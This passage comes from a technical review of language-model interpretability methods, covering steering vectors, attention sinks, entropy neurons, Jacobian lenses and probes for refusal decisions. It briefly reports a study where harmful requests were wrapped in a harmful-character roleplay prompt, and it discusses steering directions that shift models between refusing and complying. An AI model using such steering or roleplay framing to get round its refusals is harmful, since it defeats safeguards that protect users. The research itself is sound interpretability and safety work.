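In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used token cosines to decide where to steer. They studied smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce its R1 model's long written reasoning. GPT-4o labelled passages in 500 reasoning chains by behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example or adding knowledge. For each behaviour and layer, they averaged the state over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset.

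Venhoff and colleagues computed the largest cosine similarity between each steering vector and any row of the embedding matrix, which represents input tokens, and did the same with the unembedding matrix. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the embeddings was high in the first layers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lacked this peak, and its similarities were more uniform across layers. They concluded that the early Llama vectors were too closely tied to particular tokens to control behaviour, although some of those layers had scored highly on an estimate of causal effect. They excluded the early layers and steered at layer 12 in Llama and layers 24 to 29 in Qwen. Adding the vectors at these layers increased the target behaviours, and subtracting them reduced those behaviours.

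The exclusion is sensible, but the early peak suggests a problem with input tokens rather than a push on output tokens. In the first layers, the state is still largely the embedding of the word the model has just read. Backtracking passages often begin with "Wait", so an average over them will contain the embedding of "Wait" whether or not the model represents backtracking in those layers. Only the unembedding cosines relate to the next word.

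Those cosines are hard to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues used raw rows, without folding in the gain or centring, and took the maximum over the vocabulary without giving a chance level. For random rows, that level would be about 0.08 in the Llama model and 0.07 in the Qwen model, and the component that uncentred rows share could raise it. The maximum also doesn't show which token produced it. The layer-12 vector could instead be compared with the row for "Wait" minus the rows for the words that would otherwise have followed. That would bear more directly on whether the vector promotes backtracking or only the word that usually introduces it.

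## What models keep outside the main output directions

A vector with a small cosine to "Yes" and "No" has little direct effect on those words. If most of the residual stream's contents have small cosines to the output words, a small cosine is almost no evidence that a particular vector carries the choice.

Some of these contents still change the logits of other words, while those in the low-readout subspace barely affect any logits. Early research examined whether models store anything useful in this subspace.

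### Attention sinks

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda sorted the singular directions of the unembedding by strength and split them into 20 equal bands, or 256 directions per band in the 13-billion-parameter model. Cancedda called the weakest band "dark", after dark matter, and initially guessed that models might use it to carry information over long distances without disturbing the next-word prediction.

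Cancedda tested whether the weak bands mattered by removing them from a state or from one block's output and measuring the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, on 405 English web texts. When the filter acted on the feed-forward block at layer 3 of the 13-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed high until the filter let the weakest band through. This suggests that the weakest band holds more than noise, since removing only noise would barely change the loss.

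The explanation is *attention sinks*. An attention head's weights across the available positions must add up to one, so a head with no relevant information to copy must still put its weight somewhere. Models usually put it on the first token, a marker that opens every text. The block at layer 3 writes a very long vector at that position, almost entirely within the weakest band, so heads can attend to it with little effect on the logits.

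Cancedda checked this by swapping the filtered-out components between texts at the same position. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap changes every position except the first. With the swap, letting the weakest band through no longer caused a sudden drop in the loss. The drop returned when the filter acted only on the first token. Cancedda concluded that the subspace mainly serves attention sinks.

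With the sinks preserved, removing five other weak bands after layer 12 (1,280 dimensions, a quarter of the total) raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. This lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 24%, which is noticeable but modest for a cut that large.

### Changing confidence without favouring a token

The low-readout subspace can also affect probabilities through the final normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found this mechanism in individual neurons of the last feed-forward block. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. A few neurons have unusually long output vectors, even though training penalises large weights and these vectors barely change the logits. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values of the unembedding fall to nearly zero around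 the 755th, and these neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after that.

Suppose such a neuron adds a vector $q$ to the final state $h$, and $q$ is perpendicular to $h$. Since $q$ lies in the low-readout subspace, $\bar u_t\cdot q\approx 0$ for every token, so the dot product of each row with the state hardly changes. The state does get longer, however, from $\lVert h\rVert$ to $\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2}$. The normalisation divides by this length, so, leaving out output biases, every logit shrinks by the same factor:

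$$z'_t\approx z_t\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2}} .$$

When the logits shrink, the gaps between them shrink too, so the softmax spreads probability more evenly without changing the order of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues call the units that cause this *entropy neurons*, because entropy measures how evenly probability is spread.

For example, let $h$ have length 100 and $q$ length 75. Adding $q$ increases the length to 125, so every logit shrinks to 0.8 of its value. A Yes-minus-No gap of 2 becomes 1.6, and if only these two tokens matter, the probability of "Yes" falls from 88% to 83%. A gap of −2 becomes −1.6, and the probability of "Yes" rises from 12% to 17%. A gap of zero stays zero. Adding $q$, which is neither a token direction nor a decision direction, therefore cannot move the state across the decision boundary, although it changes the probability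 of both answers almost everywhere else.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting each neuron's activation to its average and measuring the change in loss, first letting the normalisation divisor change and then holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Entropy neurons also appeared in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. On repeated text, they made the models less confident about the continuation, which limits the loss when a confident guess is wrong.

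This can make the results of a steering experiment misleading if it records only the probability of "Yes". Adding $q$ raises that probability on requests the model mostly refuses, which looks like a push toward complying, and lowers it on requests the model mostly accepts, which looks like a push toward refusing. Researchers can avoid the error by counting the answers that switch or by repeating the run with the final divisor fixed.

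*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports traces of the same mechanism, found with sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rebuild each residual state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.4% of the latents were above the paper's cut-off for alignment with the ten weakest singular directions. Three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is unusually often for a sparse autoencoder.

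One pair of these latents had activity that closely followed the entropy of the model's output. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, but the change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues fixed the normalisation divisor. Some other latents in the group had almost no effect on entropy.

### Using the context

Attention sinks and confidence account for only part of what is in the low-readout subspace. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first token untouched and studied what the subspace does at the other positions. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose states have 4,096 dimensions, and took the weakest 5% of the singular directions (205).

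In their first experiment, Kuleshova and colleagues gave the models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. Models normally predict the second half almost perfectly by copying the first. The researchers swapped the low-readout components between sequences across four consecutive layers and rescaled each state to its original length. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero when the four-layer window started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. As a control, they swapped components from the middle of the singular value spectrum, choosing enough directions to damage predictions of Wikipedia text by the same amount. Copying stayed largely intact. Llama showed a smaller effect.

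In the second experiment, some questions came with a passage that contradicted the model's answer from memory. For example, an altered passage about *Crocodile Dundee* names Gyanendra of Nepal as the lead actor, whereas the model's own answer is Paul Hogan. Other questions, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, came without a passage. This time Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled the low-readout components among the positions of a single prompt at layers 20 to 23. The table gives the share of examples in which the expected answer was more probable than the alternative. For NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the expected answer is the one in the passage.

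| Model | Questions | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Weakest 5% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConflictQA (passage) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

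In Qwen, the two interventions had nearly opposite effects. This is good evidence that the low-readout components do something specific, because general damage would also have affected the memory questions. The effect also grew with the number of directions shuffled. On NQ-Swap, the share fell to 0.76 with 32 directions, 0.63 with 64 and 0.37 with 128. Llama showed the same pattern, but it was much weaker. Shuffling also disturbs information about word order, and in some early layers the control reduced use of the passage as well.

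This seems to conflict with Cancedda's finding that swapping these components at positions other than the first token did little harm. The two studies used different models and measured different things. Cancedda measured average loss on web text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found little change in loss on ordinary text in most layers. A model can predict most words of a web page well and still be unable to copy a name from a passage.

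Shuffling affected the model's reading of the passage rather than its decision about whether to trust it. When the passage's answer lost probability, the remembered answer gained almost the same amount as a plausible name found in neither the passage nor the model's memory. Shuffling therefore removed information the choice depended on, without moving the model toward trusting its memory. Losing that information is enough to flip an answer.

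Kuleshova and colleagues also scaled the components up and down. In Qwen, enlarging them relative to the rest of the state made the model follow the passage more often, and shrinking them had the opposite effect. In Llama, the gain peaked at a modest scaling strength and then declined. They also used the share of a state's length in the subspace, the "Dark Matter Ratio", to detect answers that the source text doesn't support. On one question-answering benchmark, an unsupported answer had a lower ratio than a supported one in 72–77% of random pairs, depending on the model. For two of the models, they also tested subspaces of the same size, taken from the middle of the spectrum or chosen at random, and these did little better than chance. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that the subspace may influence which tokens attention heads attend to, but how it helps a model use the passage remains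 unknown.

The low-readout subspace still affects the output. At the last layer it contained 58% of the state's length in Llama and 77% in Qwen, compared with about 22% for a random vector. Its singular values are tiny, but they multiply this large component, so the subspace supplied 25% of the logit vector's total length in Llama and 11% in Qwen.

### The rest of the stream

Most of what models compute probably lies outside this small subspace, as the 99.6% of latents in Gemma suggests. This computation can have little alignment with the word the model is about to produce. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) compared the predicted token's row with the directions along which states vary most between prompts. The study covers eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 84° to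 87° across layers, depending on the set of prompts, and fell to between 73° and 82° at the last layer.

Guda proposes that models keep most variation outside the main output directions so that it doesn't disturb the prediction. The angles between that variation and the output directions are weak evidence for this on their own, because random directions in spaces this large are nearly perpendicular.

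Guda then removed the component along the predicted token's row and sorted the remainder by how much it varied between prompts. This gave a first group of at most 12 directions, a second of at most 16, and a third of thousands. All three groups are perpendicular to the row by construction and are ordered by variance, although the paper calls the first two "prediction-proximal". Disturbing the third group at an early layer changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as disturbing either of the others. Much of this difference comes from the number of directions in the third group. Halving the length of the component in that group had about the same effect as randomising the roughly four directions in the first.

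In a later test, at about 70% of the models' depth, Guda scrambled the first group at every step of generation. This changed the first generated token on 64% of the prompts, while scrambling 12 random directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average. So directions perpendicular to the winning token's row can strongly affect which token wins. This effect need not depend on later layers, though, because a direction perpendicular to the winner's row can still align with a rival token's row. The comparison with random directions is also uneven, since scrambling high-variance directions changes the state more. Guda acknowledges that this control is imperfect, that the test used only one depth, and that nobody has repeated the analysis with other tokens in place of the predicted one.

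Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tracked the alignment layer by layer in much smaller models. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small, differing only in random seed. Four were unusable, so the results come from five. Oskin passed the output of each attention and feed-forward block through the final normalisation and unembedding, then measured the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. The angle for attention blocks was between 75° and 96° at every layer. For feed-forward blocks, it was about 85° through the middle of the network and fell to about 55° at the end.

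These angles show that most blocks contribute little toward the eventual answer. They don't support Oskin's description of the middle layers as working in directions that the unembedding discards. A block that strongly raises only "banana" produces a list of logits perpendicular to that of a block that raises only "Yes", yet the unembedding responds to both. In Oskin's own breakdown of the final logits, the perpendicular parts promote other tokens and then largely cancel.

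An intervention gives better evidence that this arrangement is useful. Attention averages vectors from several positions, so if those vectors pointed at output words, the prediction at one position would leak into the others. Oskin rotated the vectors toward the output by 10° and 20°, which raised the loss 64 and 84 times as much as random rotations of the same size. At 40°, where any rotation does serious damage, the ratio was 16. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of an average, the ratios at 10° and 20° fell to 1.05 and 1.14.

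Ordinary training tends to produce low alignment, at least in models of this size, but a working model does not require it. Oskin trained other models with a penalty that pushed every layer's logits toward the final logits. Only six of fifteen runs produced usable models, but these predicted text almost as well as the ordinary ones, with a perplexity of 19.5 compared with 19.2 (lower is better). They reached their predictions through enormous contributions from attention and feed-forward blocks that nearly cancelled.

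### Three reasons for a low cosine

If mid-layer content usually has low alignment with the output directions, low alignment can't identify a decision direction. Suppose 95% of the directions that carry a choice have a cosine below 0.05 with the answer words, and so do 95% of the directions that carry topic, length or writing style. Finding a cosine below 0.05 then doesn't change the odds that a direction carries a choice rather than one of those other features. In the toy model, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ both have a cosine of zero with the Yes-minus-No difference, but only the first affects the choice.

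A direction may have a low cosine because later layers use its content before converting it into an effect on token logits. This would be true of a decision direction, but also of the passage information in Qwen and the attention sinks. Nearly every output depends on the sinks, whichever option the model chooses, so a steering vector that disturbs one may change an answer by damaging the computation. Proof that later layers use a direction therefore would not show that it is decision-relevant.

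The content may instead affect the output through the normalisation, as the output of entropy neurons does. In that case it rarely changes the most likely token, and most of its effect disappears when the researcher fixes the final divisor. If an effect remains with the divisor fixed and is too large for the direct dot product to explain, it must come through later layers.

It is also possible that nothing uses the content any more. Some of the near-null latents in Gemma are candidates, because Sun and colleagues found them at the final layer and removing them hardly changed the output entropy. This evidence is incomplete, since two probability distributions can have the same entropy but different most likely tokens. Sun and colleagues speculate that these latents may track attention sinks, which earlier layers needed. The same vector could then be essential at layer 10 and unused at layer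 25, with the same low cosine at both.

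## Tracing a direction through the later layers

A vector added at a middle layer can have a cosine of zero with the row for "No" and still have no effect except to make the model output "No", if a later layer responds to the vector by adding that row to the residual stream. Suppose the toy model's layer also added twice the third coordinate to the first, whatever the answer format. Adding $(0,0,1)$ would then raise the Yes-minus-No gap by 4 in both formats. The vector would be a token direction that takes effect one layer late. Comparing it with the output rows would not reveal its effect, just as this comparison does not reveal the effect of the decision direction $(0,1,0)$.

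To find such delayed effects, researchers use *lenses*, which convert an intermediate state or direction into scores for output tokens.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the *logit lens* in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to an intermediate state, which, as *U-Space* (2026) points out, treats the layers in between as if they changed nothing. For a single direction, the logit lens amounts to a comparison with the output rows, which also ignores the effect of those layers.

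The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues (2023) corrects the state at each layer with a matrix and an offset before applying the unembedding. These are trained so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The correction can compensate for later layers that rotate a direction. But like a probe, the tuned lens learns from correlations, so it may rely on components of the state that no later layer uses.

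The *Jacobian lens* uses derivatives instead. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ changes the final state at that position and every later one, $p'$, and then average:

$$J^{\text{avg}}_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right],\qquad p'\geq p .$$

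The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Composing this matrix with the unembedding gives each token $t$ its own vector at layer $\ell$:

$$j_t=(J^{\text{avg}}_\ell)^{\top}\,\bar u_t .$$

Here $\bar u_t$ is the row with the normalisation weights folded in, as in *J-Comm* (2026), which uses the lens to pass information between models. The dot product $v\cdot j_t$ estimates how much adding a small amount of $v$ raises the logit of $t$, at the current position or a later one, on an average prompt. This estimate leaves out the division by the length of the final state. Replacing $J^{\text{avg}}_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

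Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative across prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word. According to them, the derivative on a single prompt mixes that disposition with the particular use of the word's concept in the prompt.

Most of this work used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian and logit lenses agreed closely in its last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens produced recognisable words where the logit lens often did not. On prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step. In roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens produced mostly noise. *U-Space* mentions a later variant, the R-Lens, that changes how the derivatives pass back through the layers and gives cleaner readings of early layers.

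### Swapping one word's vector for another's

A lens reading on its own doesn't show that the model uses the direction in question. Gurnee and colleagues therefore exchanged the vectors of two words inside the model. Put the vectors for words $a$ and $b$ side by side in a matrix $V$. The pair of coefficients $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, gives the combination of the two vectors that comes closest to the state $h$. The swap exchanges the two coefficients to give $c'$ and leaves the rest of the state alone:

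$$h\leftarrow h+V(c'-c).$$

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, a swap made the corresponding new answer the most probable in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

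The vector for "spider" might directly push the model's output toward "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' vectors. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before computing the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the same vector could be used across many kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China", for instance, should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original word's vector had been only weakly present.

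Further experiments compared the part of a direction that the lens captures with the part it doesn't. Like the unembedding rows, the lens vectors can together span the whole residual stream, so a plain projection onto them could leave no remainder. Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximated each concept's difference-in-means vector as a sum of at most 16 or 25 lens vectors with positive weights. They then swapped concepts along this sum (the lens component) alone, or along the remainder alone. For the last column of the table, they also held the concept's lens coefficients at their original values, so that later layers could not rebuild the lens component from the remainder.

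| Task and criterion | Lens vectors | Lens component | Remainder | Remainder, coefficients held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item of a given kind (new item in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Question with an unspoken step (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The lens component accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the other task. A small token-related part of a vector can therefore produce most of its effect. However, both tasks depend on a concept that has a name, and a method built from words should work best on such concepts.

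In other tasks, the model did not use the lens component even when it was present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped the vector for that language with the vector for another, such as French. The swap changed the model's answer when they asked it to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in that language. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens readings about equally often in every task, so a word's appearance in the readings does not prove that the model's current behaviour depends on it.

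### Averaging over answer formats

The toy model shows what the derivative adds and what the average takes away. Its layer turns $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ into $(x_1+2s\,x_2,\;x_2,\;x_3)$, where $s$ is $+1$ in the ordinary answer format and $-1$ in the reversed one. The matrix of derivatives is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&2s&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and pulling the row difference $u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}}=(2,0,0)$ back through the layer gives

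$$J^{\top}(2,0,0)^{\top}=(2,4s,0)^{\top}.$$

The cosine of this vector with the decision direction $(0,1,0)$ is $4s/\sqrt{20}$, which is 0.89 in the ordinary format and −0.89 in the reversed one. The logit lens gives 0 in both. Using the derivative, we would correctly conclude that the decision direction affects the answer, but we would label the same direction a push toward "Yes" in one format and toward "No" in the other.

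If half the prompts use each format, the average of $(2,4,0)$ and $(2,-4,0)$ is $(2,0,0)$, and the decision term cancels. The average of the two matrices is the identity, so the Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens. Averaging does not remove a delayed token direction. With the extra connection from the third coordinate, the pulled-back vector is $(2,4s,4)$ and its average is $(2,0,4)$, which has a cosine of 0.89 with $(0,0,1)$.

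The average depends on the mix of formats. If a share $q$ of the prompts uses the ordinary format, the average is $(2,\,4(2q-1),\,0)$. At $q=0.9$ this is $(2,3.2,0)$, whose cosine with the decision direction is 0.85. Ordinary text rarely contains an instruction to say "No" for agreement, so a lens computed from it would probably resemble this case and make a direction for complying look like a direction for the word "Yes".

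Any lens that applies one fixed map to all prompts, including the tuned lens, has this problem. It gives a direction a single score for "Yes" against "No", but a decision direction should have one score for each format, with opposite signs. A researcher can avoid the problem by averaging each format separately, or by averaging the gradient of the margin for complying instead of the gradient of the token gap. In the toy model, the gradient of the margin is $(2s,4,0)$. Averaging it over both formats gives $(0,4,0)$, which removes the token term and keeps the decision direction.

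*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that this preference is general. For a direction $v$ of length one, the length of $J^{\text{avg}}_\ell v$ is the product of three factors: the average size of the final state's response to $v$, how well the responses at different later positions agree, and *context coherence*. Context coherence is the length of the average response across contexts divided by the average length of the responses. It is 1 for a direction that acts the same way in every context. For the decision direction in the toy model, the responses are $(2,1,0)$ and $(-2,1,0)$. Their average is $(0,1,0)$, so the coherence is $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, and only the second coordinate remains, which the unembedding ignores.

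Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to predict symbols generated by a process with three hidden states, each of which took one of two values. A symbol could display a state as it was or inverted, and a key in the previous symbol indicated which. This key was a switch much like an answer format. It never inverted one state, inverted another an eighth of the time, and inverted the third half the time. In the theory, these states have coherences of 1, 0.75 and 0.

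The lens ranked the three states in the predicted order, but the trained transformers cancelled less than the theory implies. The coherence of the state inverted half the time stayed well above zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process inputs the same way in every context. Averaging over balanced formats in a real model may therefore weaken a decision direction's score without eliminating it. The parallel is inexact, because their key changes how the model should read an input symbol, whereas an answer format changes which word it should produce.

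### Input features and output features

A direction can also be associated with a word because it responds to that word in the prompt. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish such directions from those that make the model produce the word. They studied features (entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders) in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens ranked highest by the logit lens.

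The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on the logit lens list. To find those tokens, Arad and colleagues collected up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and took the token with the highest activation from each.

The *output score* comes from an intervention. They gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplified the feature by a large factor. They then took the token from the list that the model ranked highest and computed

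$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p ,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the value of $P$ with the intervention minus its value without. If amplifying a feature makes one of its words the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers scored low on both.

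One feature at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for variants of "primary" and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Later layers turned a representation of one word into a prediction of the next, so the logit lens gave the wrong word for the feature's effect.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, which rates steered text on whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating by 86% at layer 20 of the larger model (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). The paper's headline figure, a two- to threefold improvement, is relative to the lower ratings that AxBench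 originally reported, 0.191 and 0.140. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature scored below 0.1.

The output score is the wrong measure for finding features that affect a decision, because it is high for features that make the model say their own logit lens words after an unrelated opening. A feature that changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" in one format and from "No" to "Yes" in another could score near zero. The middle-layer features that score low on both measures may include such features, but the scores don't distinguish them from features that do nothing of interest.

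### Directions that redirect attention

Some directions affect the output by changing which earlier words the model uses. Each attention head computes a query and a key at every position. The dot product of a position's query with an earlier position's key determines how much information the head copies from the earlier position to the later one. A vector that changes a query or a key can therefore change where the head copies from, even if it doesn't resemble the vector for any word.

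Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for such features using only the model's weights. They multiplied each feature's output vector, after normalisation, by the query and key matrices of every head in the next layer. If these products are $q_i$ for feature $i$ and $k_j$ for feature $j$, the attention score between the two in a head with $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions is

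$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Applying the softmax to these scores gives a simulated attention pattern among features. Liu and Deng called a feature a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, it gave over 95% of its attention to ten other features. They called a feature a *key hub* if the ten features that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds occurred at every depth in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

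They then removed individual features on prompts that strongly activated them. As a control, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had an output vector of the same length. Removing a query specialist changed the relevant head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as the control did, taking the median in each set of comparisons. Removing a key hub changed it 9 to 37 times as much. These figures don't measure how often the model's answer changed.

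In Gemma, features that matched a coherent group of tokens generally had weaker attention scores than the rest. But in the early layers of Llama, features tied to input tokens could have stronger scores, so attention features and word features are not strict opposites.

An averaged lens captures redirected attention poorly because the effect of attending to another position depends on what that position contains. For example, a direction that makes the model attend more to the instruction setting the answer format might make "Yes" more likely after one prompt, "No" more likely after another, and neither more likely when there is no such instruction. The derivative for a single prompt includes these effects, but few would add up across a thousand prompts. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar lens results when they held the attention patterns fixed while computing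 the derivatives.

### Words that name a choice

A clear list of words from a lens may reveal little about how a direction affects behaviour. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied the Jacobian lens to a difference-in-means direction in Qwen3-32B. The direction runs from states in which the model plays a character to its default assistant state. They computed it separately in 31 languages and approximated each result as a sum of lens vectors. The first vector chosen was the one for "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages.

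These words fit an assistant loosely. But when Yoo and colleagues put harmful requests inside a prompt that told the model to play a harmful character, steering toward the assistant side reduced the rate at which the model gave clear help from 51% to 23%, averaged over nine languages. A push toward the word "recommendations" would hardly explain this drop, and nobody would have predicted it from that word.

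In another case, the lens words did name the choice. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a series of its earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to repeat its last choice or switch, answering with one letter. At intermediate layers, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Swapping the vectors for these two sets of words changed the answer from A to B after the happy outcome and from B to A after the sad one.

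This is closer to a decision direction than anything the output rows could reveal, because the vectors belong to words that the model was not going to say. But the last choice was A in both prompts, so repeating always meant "A" and switching always meant "B". The exchanged vectors could therefore have pushed the model toward a letter rather than toward repeating or switching. With a history that ended in B, replacing "repeat" with "switch" should change the answer from B to A if the vectors carry the choice to repeat or switch, but leave it at B if they carry the letter.

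## What a probe shows about a decision

Unlike a lens, which translates residual stream states into words that researchers can search for a choice, a linear probe is trained on the choices themselves. Its inputs are states from before the model has written its choice, and its labels record what the model went on to do. Researchers usually score such a probe by *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random example of one choice than to a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

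If the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt alone determines the choice, so some function of the prompt's states must predict it. This makes a high probe score less surprising. The score also shows that a linear function can predict the choice, but that function may rely on anything that accompanies the choice, such as the length of the request, which $x_3$ tracked in the toy model.

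The position of the probe also limits what it can predict. When a model samples its tokens at random, it may refuse a prompt in one run and help with the same prompt in another. The state at the last prompt token is identical in both runs, so a probe there can at best estimate the probability of refusal.

### Rival explanations and their controls

Suppose a probe predicts from the last token of the prompt whether an assistant will refuse. If the model refuses most requests about weapons and accepts most requests about gardening, a probe that detects only the topic will score well. Researchers can address this with *matched prompts*, which are requests on the same topic that lead to different choices, such as questions about a medicine's safe dose and its lethal dose. They then score the probe within each topic.

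The wording of the prompt can mislead in the same way, for instance if most refused requests are commands and most accepted ones are questions. Researchers can control for this by training the probe on some wordings and testing it on *held-out templates*, which are wordings not used in training.

A *text-only baseline*, a classifier given only the words of the prompt, addresses both problems. If it scores 0.90, a probe that scores 0.92 adds very little. A probe must beat this baseline to show that it detects the model's decision, but beating it is not enough. Simple baselines ignore word order, so a probe may do better only because the model's activations encode what the request means, regardless of how the model will respond.

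A probe for refusal may also be detecting the next word rather than the decision. Just before a model writes "No", its state has to contain the information the unembedding needs to produce that word. To test for this, a researcher can train a second probe to predict the next word from the same states, then check whether the choice is still readable in cases where the choice and the next word differ.

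The last alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy is chance. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, provided the points have no special alignment. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 examples, and it can still fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples, so only its score on unseen examples counts. In the *permuted labels* control, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, to measure the score that chance alone produces.

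| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the request | Matched prompts | The probe separates the choices within a topic |
| Surface form of the prompt | Held-out templates | The score holds on unseen wordings |
| Any cue in the prompt's words | Text-only baseline | The probe clearly beats the words alone |
| Word about to be emitted | Second probe for the next word | The choice is readable where the next word differs from it |
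| Chance separation | Permuted labels, unseen examples | Shuffled labels score at chance |

Permuted labels can't replace the other controls, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the topic as well as to the choice. A probe that reads only the topic will therefore easily beat one trained on shuffled labels. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes consistently beat permuted labels in five models, but the paper reports only three where, across most layers, they also beat a classifier using the scenario's words.

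### Tool calls before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models that write out their reasoning before acting choose whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. They used Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. The first, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice examples, and a tool call is the right action in about 57% of them. The second combines two parts of BFCL, a collection of tool-use tasks. The available tools fit the request in one part but not in the other.

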